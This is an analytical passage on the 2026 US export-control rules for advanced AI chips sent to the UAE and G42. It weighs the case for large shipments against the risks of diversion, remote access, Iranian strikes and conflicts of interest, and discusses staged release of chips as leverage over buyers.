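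The timetable is also fast for an agency whose ordinary licence reviews were taking months. If G42 has to apply again, it should do so by the start of March to allow for the 35 days. It may need longer, because BIS set a deadline for starting to amend the list but not for finishing.

### What became of the earlier terms

The July rule removed the need for a licence, and with it most of the ways BIS could have released chips to G42 in batches. In the table below, "reportedly" marks terms that only anonymous sources have described.

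| | Before July 10, 2026 | Under the July rule, for listed buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Volume cap | Reportedly 500,000 chips a year for the country; officially up to 35,000 in G42's licence | None |
| Reserved share | Reportedly 80% for American companies | None |
| Security conditions | "Rigorous" conditions in G42's licence, unpublished | No specific security standard; general bans on certain users and uses still apply |
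| Reporting | Required by G42's licence, details unpublished | No regular reports on chip stocks or customers; ordinary export records |
| Grounds for stopping deliveries | BIS could refuse the next licence; any specific triggers unpublished | No specific triggers; G42 and Core42's approval expires on April 6, 2027 |

The reported cap could survive as an understanding between the governments. BIS called the rule "consistent with" the framework of May 2025, and wrote that it would not compromise the building of digital infrastructure in the United States. Without a published number, outsiders can't check the claim. BIS also didn't create a procedure for counting chips against a cap before they are shipped. A seller that has confirmed the buyer and end users are on the list can ship without asking for a licence, so officials who wanted to enforce the 80/20 split would have to find another way,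 such as informal pressure on Nvidia.

The missing security conditions are more surprising. The conditions in the November 2025 licence should still apply to chips that G42 received under it, but the rule contains nothing comparable for chips that arrive without a licence. G42 may well run all its hardware under one compliance system, and it promised American officials early in 2026 that it would build a monitoring system for them. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* also cites the Microsoft-G42 assurance agreement and the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led economic security initiative that the UAE joined in January 2026. The embassy has an obvious interest in presenting these as a solid framework. These commitments may be useful, but BIS did not make any of them a condition of being on the list.

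BIS kept its general restrictions. Part 744 of the regulations still applies to buyers on the list, and it requires licences for certain dangerous uses and users, including companies on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis says the usual bans on evasion, conspiracy and helping someone else break the rules also still apply. A seller that knows a violation is likely can't go ahead just because the buyer is on the list. But these restrictions mostly depend on someone knowing about the misuse, and the July rule gives BIS no new source of information about it.

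BIS expected the rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications and $950 in paperwork a year. That estimate covers all the goods in the rule, not only chips. The number of applications is small because a single one can cover tens of thousands of chips. Each application also gave officials a chance to ask questions before delivery.

### Where BIS still decides case by case

Every other buyer in the UAE still needs a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* confirms. These buyers include private companies and the state-owned corporations that BIS excluded from the government category.

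BIS wrote in the rule's preamble that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi, for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. The statement is not in the regulation itself, so MGX still needs a licence each time. "Involving" could cover a project in which MGX is an investor and another company receives the chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren immediately objected to the statement. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews.

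Saudi Arabia got nothing from the July rule. Humain announced plans in November 2025 to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and hours later the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 for the company. In October 2026 Humain announced a smaller programme with Nvidia, of around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). The first stage was due to start before the end of the year. The programme would fit within the 2025 authorisation if Humain had used little of it, but neither Humain nor BIS has published a running total.

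The different treatment of the two countries also affects American companies. xAI can send chips to its own operation in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but the approved-entity list doesn't cover the 500-megawatt data centre it plans with Humain in Saudi Arabia. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati arrangement to become a template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf countries.

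### The November rule on remote access

BIS partly filled the gap on remote access four months later. An interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 required a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation.

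The new requirement should apply to G42, Microsoft and the other listed buyers in the UAE, because it covers data centres anywhere in the world and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it in Part 744, which still applies to companies on the approved-entity list. If a data centre takes on such customers after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain the licence, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

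BIS set the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up the computing power across data centres that work together as one system. The threshold equals about 760 H100s but only about 200 GB300s, because the measure uses each chip's best score and the GB300 scores highest on 4-bit numbers. Two hundred GB300s are less than 1% of the 35,000 chips in G42's licence. At full capacity, 760 H100s would take more than two years to reach the January 2025 threshold of 10^26 operations. Chinese customers could therefore still rent enough computing power for smaller projects, but would need a BIS licence to train a leading model. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

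The November rule also imposed licence requirements on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but it exempted American companies there if the seller reports the shipments. In July, BIS had not attached that condition to the same companies' chips in the UAE.

BIS's summary of the November rule announces no change to the Emirati list. But BIS repealed the worldwide chip licence requirement left over from the Diffusion Rule, which it had relied on in July to keep control of the most powerful chips in the UAE. It also amended the section of the regulations that the approved-entity list refers to, so exporters can no longer rely on the July wording alone. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence to continue, about seven weeks before G42's approval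 runs out.

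## The case for shipping at scale

The July rule gave supporters of large shipments most of what they wanted. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both White House AI advisers, had argued for such shipments since May 2025. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI will use the Abu Dhabi campus, publicly sided with Sacks that month, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Hails Trump's AI Strategy In Middle East As Power Move*. Microsoft and Nvidia also pressed Washington to loosen the restrictions on friendly countries. Many of these supporters stand to profit from the sales, though their arguments may still be right.

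Supporters of shipping at scale mostly judge the AI race with China by whose technology the world uses. Sacks said at Davos in January 2026 that China will have won if everyone is using Chinese technology in five years, and that the United States will have won if they are using American chips and models. By that standard, a chip sold to Abu Dhabi is a gain. The newsletter ChinaTalk objects that market share matters less than who gets to use the computing power.

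### Chips in American hands

Krishnan expected American companies to run, host and maintain the vast majority of the chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025), a summary of an interview. A company that runs a data centre decides who gets an account, keeps the usage logs and can cut a customer off. If that company is Microsoft or Oracle, US authorities can fine it or prosecute its staff, and serving one illicit customer would put its whole business at risk. Reserving four fifths of the chips for American companies should therefore keep most of the computing power under American control.

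Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, call the fear of diversion to China "overplayed" in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, because G42 has close ties to American companies and would rent some of its own chips to them. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, later said at Davos that the chips in the company's first licence would serve "top customers in the US such as Microsoft and OpenAI", according to Combs (2026) in *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*.

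But an American tenant that runs the chips does not control the site, which G42 is building. The tenant can encrypt its data, lock its server rooms and employ its own technicians, and it would notice if a row of servers disappeared. It would still depend on its landlord for the building and probably for electricity and cooling, and it could do little if the Emirati government took over the site. The reserved share therefore protects better against secret misuse than against open seizure, which would be a drastic step for a country that relies on American military support.

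Security against outside attackers is a separate matter. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes its researchers' tour of a G42 data centre. G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that its controls matched typical American commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence to the contrary. They doubted that commercial-grade security would be enough against state-sponsored attackers, but had the same doubt about data centres in the United States.

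The remaining 20% is harder to defend. G42's reported share was 100,000 chips a year, though Patel and colleagues call non-American operations "a tiny portion of the pie". If those chips were GB300s, they would match about 250,000 H100s and could in theory reach the January 2025 threshold of 10^26 training operations in under three days. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that the 320,000 H100s allowed to a company like G42 under the Diffusion Rule would have put it about a year behind the frontier in 2027. G42 could have passed that total in its second year. It would also have chosen its own customers for these chips, under unpublished licence conditions.

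The custody argument also fits the reported 2025 deal better than the 2026 law. The July rule reserves no chips for American operators, so G42 could get much more than a fifth of the country's chips. Selling a majority of G42 to Americans might restore some US oversight, but it wouldn't by itself change who runs the server rooms.

### Power and money from the Gulf

Patel and colleagues argued that American electricity grids were reaching their physical limits just as AI companies wanted to build more data centres. Europe had its own power shortages and slow permitting, while the Gulf had cheap energy and a great deal of money. American companies could put chips there that would otherwise wait for a grid connection at home, increasing the total computing power available to them. Sacks made a simpler version of the argument at Davos when he said the campus could relieve some of the pressure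 on American electricity supplies.

The Middle East Institute describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon". On this view, more computing power produces more capable AI, so the United States should add capacity abroad as well as at home. Gulf funds can also finance hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies more cheaply. Patel and colleagues noted that even the richest hyperscalers had begun to rely on outside lenders, while smaller cloud companies could lose a project to a single rise in interest rates.

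Krishnan thought the press had missed the best part of the deal, the matching investment in American data centres. By June 2026 the UAE and its partners had committed to 5.7 gigawatts of new American capacity, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026). That is more than the 5 gigawatts planned for Abu Dhabi, although committing to capacity is far from building it. The commitment also slightly weakens the claim that America has run out of power, because if Emirati money can get 5.7 gigawatts built there, the shortage was at least partly a shortage of money.

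The case for shipping at scale depends on which input is scarcest. A site in Abu Dhabi adds computing power if electricity is the scarcest input, but mostly moves computing power from one country to another if chips are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on these issues in the Trump and Biden administrations, thinks chips are now the scarcest. Eastland and King report in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that he warned the July rule would worsen an "already extreme supply shortage" in the United States. Speakers at the business council's dinner that June, most of them friendly to the deal, also called memory chips a growing constraint on data centres.

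McGuire's objection is strongest for the chips G42 rents to its own customers. A chip that OpenAI uses in Abu Dhabi still serves an American company, and if it would otherwise have sat unused in a Texas warehouse for lack of power, exporting it takes nothing from anyone in America.

The claim that the Gulf builds data centres faster than the United States has become harder to support since the war with Iran. Just Security estimates that before the war, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, compared with two years in the United States. The gap might have been larger for gigawatt sites, which strain American grids. Just Security then assumed a six-month wartime delay, 10% higher construction costs outside the computing equipment and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of capital spending. Under those fairly mild assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably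 earn less than one in the United States. Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain went offline in early March 2026 and were still down that summer.

### Would Huawei have filled the gap?

Sacks often warned of the danger of refusing to sell the chips. In June 2025 he said Biden's restrictions would "push them into the arms of China", and that if Huawei's AI chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost" (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). Krishnan compared the chips to Microsoft Windows. A country that has bought American hardware, adapted its models to it and built applications on it would find it expensive to switch, so the first supplier could keep the customer for decades. He wanted America to become that supplier before the Chinese alternatives matured.

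The immediate problem with this argument is Huawei's output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. Chavez cites a report that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance when running trained models. The table applies that figure to all of Huawei's chips and counts each American chip as a GB300, equivalent to two and a half H100s.

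| | Chips | Approximate H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's maximum output in 2025 | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| Huawei's planned 910C output in 2026 | 600,000 | 360,000 |
| G42's November 2025 licence | 35,000 | 87,500 |
| G42's reported yearly share | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Reported yearly cap for the UAE | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |

These numbers are rough, and other estimates of Huawei's output differ, but the numbers would have to be very wrong for the short-term argument to hold. Huawei's entire 2025 production would have covered less than half of G42's reported yearly share and about a tenth of the cap. In 2026, Huawei could have supplied G42's share only by sending more than two thirds of its planned 910Cs to that one foreign customer. China was short of AI chips itself, and as ChinaTalk points out, each chip it exported would have left one fewer at home, which hawks in Washington might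 even have welcomed.

Patel and colleagues favour the deal but concede that Huawei lacked the capacity to export. Just Security treated Huawei's ability to fill the gap as an open question in 2025. Patel and colleagues see Huawei's lack of capacity as a reason to sell quickly, while there is no competitor. Their argument is better than Sacks's because it concerns the market of 2028 or 2030 rather than what Abu Dhabi could have bought in 2025. But it depends on an early American lead surviving several generations of hardware.

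China can also gain influence without supplying chips. American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* argues that the earlier controls ceded influence over the region's AI sector to China, and raises concerns about Chinese AI in security systems, cities and industry. Selling the UAE Nvidia chips may help American companies compete for that business, but it doesn't prevent anyone from running Chinese models on those chips.

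### "They don't walk out doors"

Sacks said the chips would be hard to smuggle to China because they come in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, and "they don't walk out doors". An inspector could check on them, he said, by going to the data centre and counting them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same point in August 2025 and thought smuggling got more attention than it deserved, according to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026).

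The case for shipping at scale has some merit for a finished campus, where the chips would be easy to check. At 72 GPUs to a rack, G42's 35,000 chips would fill fewer than 500 racks, and the full 500,000 would fill about 7,000. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could check a good sample in a day, and an American tenant's staff would see the racks all year.

Smugglers can divert servers without taking anything out of a working data centre. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that the group routed $2.5 billion of servers through a front company in Southeast Asia and filled a warehouse with thousands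 of fakes. To fool auditors, they allegedly used hair dryers to move shipping labels from the real packages to the fakes. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, an auditor who only counted the boxes would have found nothing wrong.

Deceiving an inspector was much easier at that warehouse than it would be at a campus where OpenAI is running its models, because dummy servers can't answer a customer's requests. But the case shows that the counting argument is weakest between the factory and the data centre, and at smaller sites with no American tenant, where G42 can also take deliveries under the July rule.

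Staged deliveries also need someone to count the racks, which the July rule does not require for G42. Four days after BIS issued the rule, its head told Congress that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) puts the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas at 25 worldwide and requests money to raise it to 65.

Sacks also argued in March 2026 that he didn't think Iran would be bombing Emirati data centres if they were serving China. This is weak evidence, because the data centres Iran hit were Amazon's, and their American ownership was reason enough to attack them. The strikes also don't show who rents the chips in other data centres.

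### Batches as a bridge, and as a delay

Supporters of large shipments disagree about staging, but some accept small batches as a way to build trust. The Middle East Institute called the 35,000 chips "modest" but valued the approval because it created a legal route for far larger shipments. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state, praised G42's voluntary plan to track its chips as "a pilot for a potential model" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Sacks himself spoke of "trust but verify". On this view, an early batch lets the buyer show what it can do, and the next one should be bigger and arrive sooner.

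Others worry mainly about delay. A half-built data centre earns nothing, and its chips lose value while officials deliberate. Sacks raised the diplomatic risk in a question that became the headline of *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'* (Combs, 2025). Just Security reports that Emirati leaders were growing frustrated by early summer 2026. Yet the UAE kept its investment pledges throughout the delays. It also stayed with American suppliers, though it had little choice because so few Huawei chips were on offer. There is therefore little evidence that delay drives the UAE away.

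By July the second view had largely prevailed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the upgrade partly by the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology. It added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of Cerebras, a chip maker G42 has sought to buy from, called it good policy to keep countries "who support our values" within the American technology ecosystem. G42 credited years of work on compliance and promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards".

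The boldest claim was that the upgrade would strengthen AI security. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, made this argument and dismissed some of the commentary on the upgrade as "inaccurate", according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). In June he had told the business council's dinner that the important word was "verified", and that the controls had to be practical as well as reliable. A trusted buyer with good controls might well be safer than a resentful one looking for other suppliers. But the July rule added no means of verification.

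In August, two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask which specific changes in the UAE's conduct had persuaded officials that it no longer posed a diversion risk (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They also asked for the text of any agreements between the US and UAE governments on preventing diversion.

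## The case that staging leaves the main risks in place

Other critics doubt that any change in the UAE's conduct could justify exports on this scale. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) described China hawks in both parties who distrusted the Gulf states because of their trade ties with China. In objecting to the July rule, Chris McGuire cited the chip shortage and also warned that the UAE would become a leading computing hub "but also a backdoor for China", Eastland and King report.

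Staged release is worthwhile only if smaller, slower deliveries reduce the harms these critics fear, but such deliveries would make little difference to several of those harms.

### Small batches, large stock

Staging controls how fast chips arrive, but it doesn't limit how many end up in the country. Carnegie researchers Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) offered rough thresholds for the total in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*. They thought tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk if the main aim was to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States. That many chips could still run nuclear weapons models or sophisticated intelligence analysis, but so could a rented cluster elsewhere.

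The table compares their thresholds with the Emirati numbers, again counting a GB300 as two and a half H100s.

| Chips for G42 | H100 equivalents | Carnegie researchers' view in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 licence | 87,500 | Roughly within the manageable range |
| Two years of its reported share | 500,000 | Above the 400,000 or so that would put a Gulf company on track for frontier-scale data centres |
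| Whole deal, according to Bloomberg's sources | 1 million to 1.5 million | Possibly enough for the world's largest training cluster |

Five batches of the size in this licence would take G42 past 400,000, though the licence looks modest on its own. An official reviewing the fifth batch would see a buyer with four clean reports asking for the same amount as last time. The review would not require the official to consider whether the total had become too large.

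The reported national cap had a similar weakness. At 500,000 chips a year, the UAE would receive 2.5 million in five years, about as many as the full 5-gigawatt campus could power. If the campus took five years to build, the cap would hardly have slowed the project.

Once the chips are in the Gulf, Washington can't easily get them back. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* calls the policy "almost impossible to reverse" for this reason. BIS can refuse the next batch, but the buyer keeps the chips it already has until they wear out or become obsolete. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that this takes three to five years.

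The best reply is that fixed thresholds quickly become outdated. When the Carnegie researchers wrote, the largest AI data centre in the world reportedly had around 200,000 H100s. A year later, Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate that the US would produce 6.89 million B300-class chips in 2026. By that estimate, 400,000 H100s are equivalent to about 2% of one year's production. A G42 that looked alarming in 2025 might be a mid-sized operator by 2028, particularly if American companies do own most of the other chips in the country.

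A stricter staged scheme could deal with this objection fairly well. BIS could cap each buyer's total installed computing power, excluding retired chips, and raise the cap as the frontier moves. It could also spread the chips among competing companies, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended, because a government would find it hard to seize several data centres and combine them.

### The first cluster is enough

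Theft of model weights doesn't depend on the number of chips. A site with 5,000 chips holds the same complete copy from the first day as a site with 500,000, so a thief doesn't need to wait for later deliveries.

The risk from remote access depends on the number of chips, but the first batch would be large enough to pose it. G42's 35,000 chips could in theory perform 10^26 training operations, the January 2025 threshold, in about a week. Just Security objected in July that BIS had imposed its limits on Chinese remote access through export licences, which the listed buyers no longer needed. The November rule restored some of those limits, but only for exporters and operators who know who their large customers are.

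The critics also have specific reasons to distrust G42. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority staff, cites press reports that US intelligence caught the company providing American technology that China used to improve its missiles. It also cites reporting that G42 obscured its Chinese ties by moving its holdings there to a new investment firm. In an August letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited another report that intercepted communications showed China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms.

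These intelligence claims reached the public through unnamed officials, journalists and then the president's political opponents, so outsiders can't judge how reliable they are. If they are right, the main problem was the movement of technology and know-how, which counting server racks would not have revealed.

Jacob Helberg told the February 2026 hearing that G42's ties to China had been severed "to the best of his knowledge", according to MEXC. He said officials had done "a very thorough due diligence" and that the Emirati government had taken verifiable steps to address American concerns. His assurance carries some weight, because G42 did remove its Huawei equipment and Helberg was speaking to Congress. But it concerns the host's intentions, and the Center on Global Energy Policy points out that a harmful transfer need not be intentional, since Chinese and Russian spies would target the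 hardware whatever the host wanted. Sacks's earlier claim in Riyadh that there was "not a risk" with "a friend like Saudi Arabia" also overlooks the possibility that outsiders could steal from a friendly host.

Supporters can fairly answer that keeping chips out of the Gulf wouldn't solve either problem. CFR's *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) notes that Chinese firms have already used shell companies to reach leading American chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia. State-sponsored hackers can also attack a data centre in Virginia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy did not want a complete ban on Chinese customers, because they thought the United States gained something from keeping them dependent on foreign clouds. They would have barred Chinese customers only from training advanced models and from military or intelligence work.

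Staging could help here only if the hardest checks came first. BIS could require an outside security test before the first cluster starts running, and another before anyone loads a leading model onto it. It could also require customer logs before each new batch, which might reveal a Chinese tenant within months. Stolen weights have no equivalent remedy, because refusing the next batch would punish the host for poor security but leave the thief with the model.

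### Chips that could have stayed at home

A week before Trump reached the Gulf, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy made the case against offshoring in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Foreign Policy, 2025). American companies were struggling to find enough computing power at home, they argued, so the chips were worth more than the Gulf seemed to be offering. They saw fewer risks in limited sales to data centres that American companies operated.

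Democratic senators said more bluntly that the deals would deprive American developers of "highly sought-after chips needed here". Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a Washington think tank, was more worried about dependence. He wrote that if the United States does not build enough power plants and its companies come to rely on Gulf energy to train their models, the Saudis and Emiratis will gain "immense long-term leverage".

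The loss of chips is real but limited. Using the production estimate that Feith cited, the full 500,000 chips would be about 7% of the 2026 total, and G42's 100,000 about 1.5%. American companies would lose closer to 1.5%, because they would be using most of the other chips themselves. Even a 7% loss would cause a noticeable but not disastrous delay, and only if the United States would have had the power and buildings to run all of those chips.

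Supporters doubt that American grids could have powered these chips, and they count on the matching investment to add capacity at home. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy were sceptical of such promises in general. They warned that headline investment figures often include projects already under way, in which case the United States would be trading chips for data centres it was going to get anyway.

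Staging could address the loss of American capacity more directly than it could the other objections. BIS could release each batch only after a matching amount of new American capacity had started running, with an engineer's meter reading as proof. In 2025 Lutnick held up licences to get something similar, but he appears to have accepted plans instead of running capacity. A meter reading would not fix the dependence that Eitel describes, because if every batch passes its checks, American AI companies end up with more of their computing power in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati government has more to bargain with.

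### What the Iranian strikes hit

A buyer that meets every condition can still lose the data centre to an attack. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", separate data centres meant to back one another up. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain at the same time. Customers who had planned for a fire or a power cut in one building had no working backup nearby.

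At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit its Bahrain data centres again (Just Security). On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. The whole Bahrain region was also effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The damage there exceeded what Amazon had designed its multi-zone services to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). More than six months after the first strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment and had given no date for restoring service.

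Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military. They also released a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus. This complicates the custody argument, because American operators make diversion less likely but may make the site a more attractive target. The finished 5-gigawatt campus would hold about $190 billion of buildings and equipment on ten square miles, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

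A strike would also make later checks harder. Some chips would burn, firefighters would soak others, and engineers might move the rest to another building. An inspector who then found 2,000 chips missing would struggle to tell whether they had been destroyed or stolen.

Backups can reduce part of this risk. Amazon said most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. An AI company can likewise keep copies of its models elsewhere, so it would lose computing time and expensive hardware but not necessarily its work. The UAE is also considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

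Small batches do help here, because chips still in Taiwan are out of Iran's reach. BIS could pause deliveries while the fighting lasts and require operators to spread the chips over several sites. But a pause would withhold chips from a buyer that had done nothing wrong, and it would be hard to explain to the Emiratis, whose support for the American campaign was one of the official reasons for the July upgrade.

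### The stake in World Liberty

All of these remedies depend on American officials judging the checks impartially. The critics' most serious charge is that the officials can't, because G42's chairman is in business with the president's family.

According to the minority staff's report, entities associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy the half-billion-dollar stake, 49% of the families' cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while remaining at G42.

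In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would pay for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with World Liberty's new dollar-linked token. The issuer of such a token can earn interest on the dollars behind it. The report cites a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% yield would bring in $80 million a year, with about $30 million of that going to the Trump family. Accountable.US, a watchdog group, highlighted the New York Times' finding that the White House agreed to the Emirati chip deal two weeks after the token deal.

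The Wall Street Journal revealed the 49% stake in January 2026. In June, five senior Democratic senators wrote to the Republican chairmen of their committees asking for hearings, and the Senate Banking Committee published the letter. After the July rule, Warren called the decision "corrupt" and put Trump's gain from the deal at $263 million, citing his financial disclosure.

Trump has said he did not know about the deal when it was signed, according to The Defiant. The administration's other answers are Helberg's denial in February and the military reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security gave for the July upgrade. The CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* found no evidence in the rule itself that the investment had influenced it.

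The public evidence shows who paid whom and when, but no agreement to trade money for chips. The minority staff write only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Some of the history also fits that theory badly. G42 waited ten months after the purchase for a licence that covered only about a third of its reported yearly share, and Humain got the same allowance on the same day. The July rule is more suspicious, because Saudi Arabia got nothing comparable and officials reportedly overrode their own experts. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* cites three former officials and two other people who said the administration ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department.

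A conflict of interest can weaken staged release even if nobody took a bribe. A compliance check is useful only if some official is willing to fail the buyer, and failing G42 would mean holding up a company whose chairman has paid the president's family a great deal of money. An ambitious official could go easy on G42 without being told to. Since BIS has published neither G42's licence conditions nor any results, outsiders also can't tell whether a pass was earned or given as a favour. If G42 failed a check under a later administration, it could plausibly call the decision political revenge, which could undermine the result even if the failure was genuine.

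In February 2026 G42 announced its own "Assurance Compute Framework" as part of its role in Pax Silica. The minority staff also argue that this lets a company that wants more chips define the standards for receiving them. Buyers often know their own systems best, so they should have some input, but someone else should set the standards they have to meet.

BIS could reduce the problem by publishing the conditions, hiring outside assessors and sending their findings to Congress. It could also restore the formal role that the Defense and Energy departments had in the 2024 programme. A president could still overrule the result, but doing so would be more visible. Republican chairmen controlled hearings in June, but Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and can call hearings from January, about three months before G42's approval expires.

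## The case for staged release as leverage

Some writers would sell chips to the Gulf in batches, releasing each one only if the buyer has kept its commitments. A company has good reason to keep its promises while it is waiting for its next delivery, but little once it has everything it ordered. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe the threat of cutting off future licences as Washington's strongest tool for making buyers comply.

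Hardly anyone has turned this idea into a schedule. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, from 2025, comes closest, suggesting that "future tranches" depend on equal progress in building data centres in the United States. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* would make continued access conditional on cutting ties with Chinese technology, but does not divide the chips into batches. Hannan Hussain, in New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, would let the number of suspected diversions influence the size of future shipments. The Middle East Institute wants BIS to publish its conditions, but it also wants a massive build-out and has not asked for batches that have to be earned.

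### What a buyer would have to show

Most of these writers want limits on Chinese involvement. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, wants no Chinese construction companies on the sites and no Huawei equipment mixed with American hardware. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would also rule out data centre companies partly owned by Chinese investment firms. Chavez expected the Gulf licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel, and to give American officials inspection rights. An inspector could check much of this from equipment lists, staff records and share registers.

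Lawfare goes further and suggests that the UAE and Saudi Arabia restrict their investments in Chinese chip and AI companies, and that both governments replace Chinese cloud services with American ones. The UAE's TAMM platform for government services, for example, runs on Tencent's cloud.

The investment demand covers Chinese holdings that a test of G42's own shareholdings would have missed, because Sheikh Tahnoon also controls the firm that took them over from G42. But it would make a chip delivery depend on what an Emirati fund does in Beijing, which nobody at the data centre can control.

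Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list further requests that Washington could make, such as an end to joint military exercises with China. They acknowledge that linking so many issues has drawbacks. One is that if a batch of chips depends on a dozen favours, the Emiratis could negotiate, offering a diplomatic concession to make up for a missed security condition. A short list of conditions about the chips and their users would be easier to enforce.

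The proposals differ less on customer screening and site security. In *Global Compute and National Security*, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) asks for strict customer screening and strong physical and cyber protection for valuable models, with the Diffusion Rule's requirements as a baseline. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have large sites follow the National Security Agency's guidance and meet the standard for federal contractors who handle unclassified data. That standard may be too low for a building that holds a leading model's weights, since foreign intelligence services would try much harder to steal those than most unclassified files.

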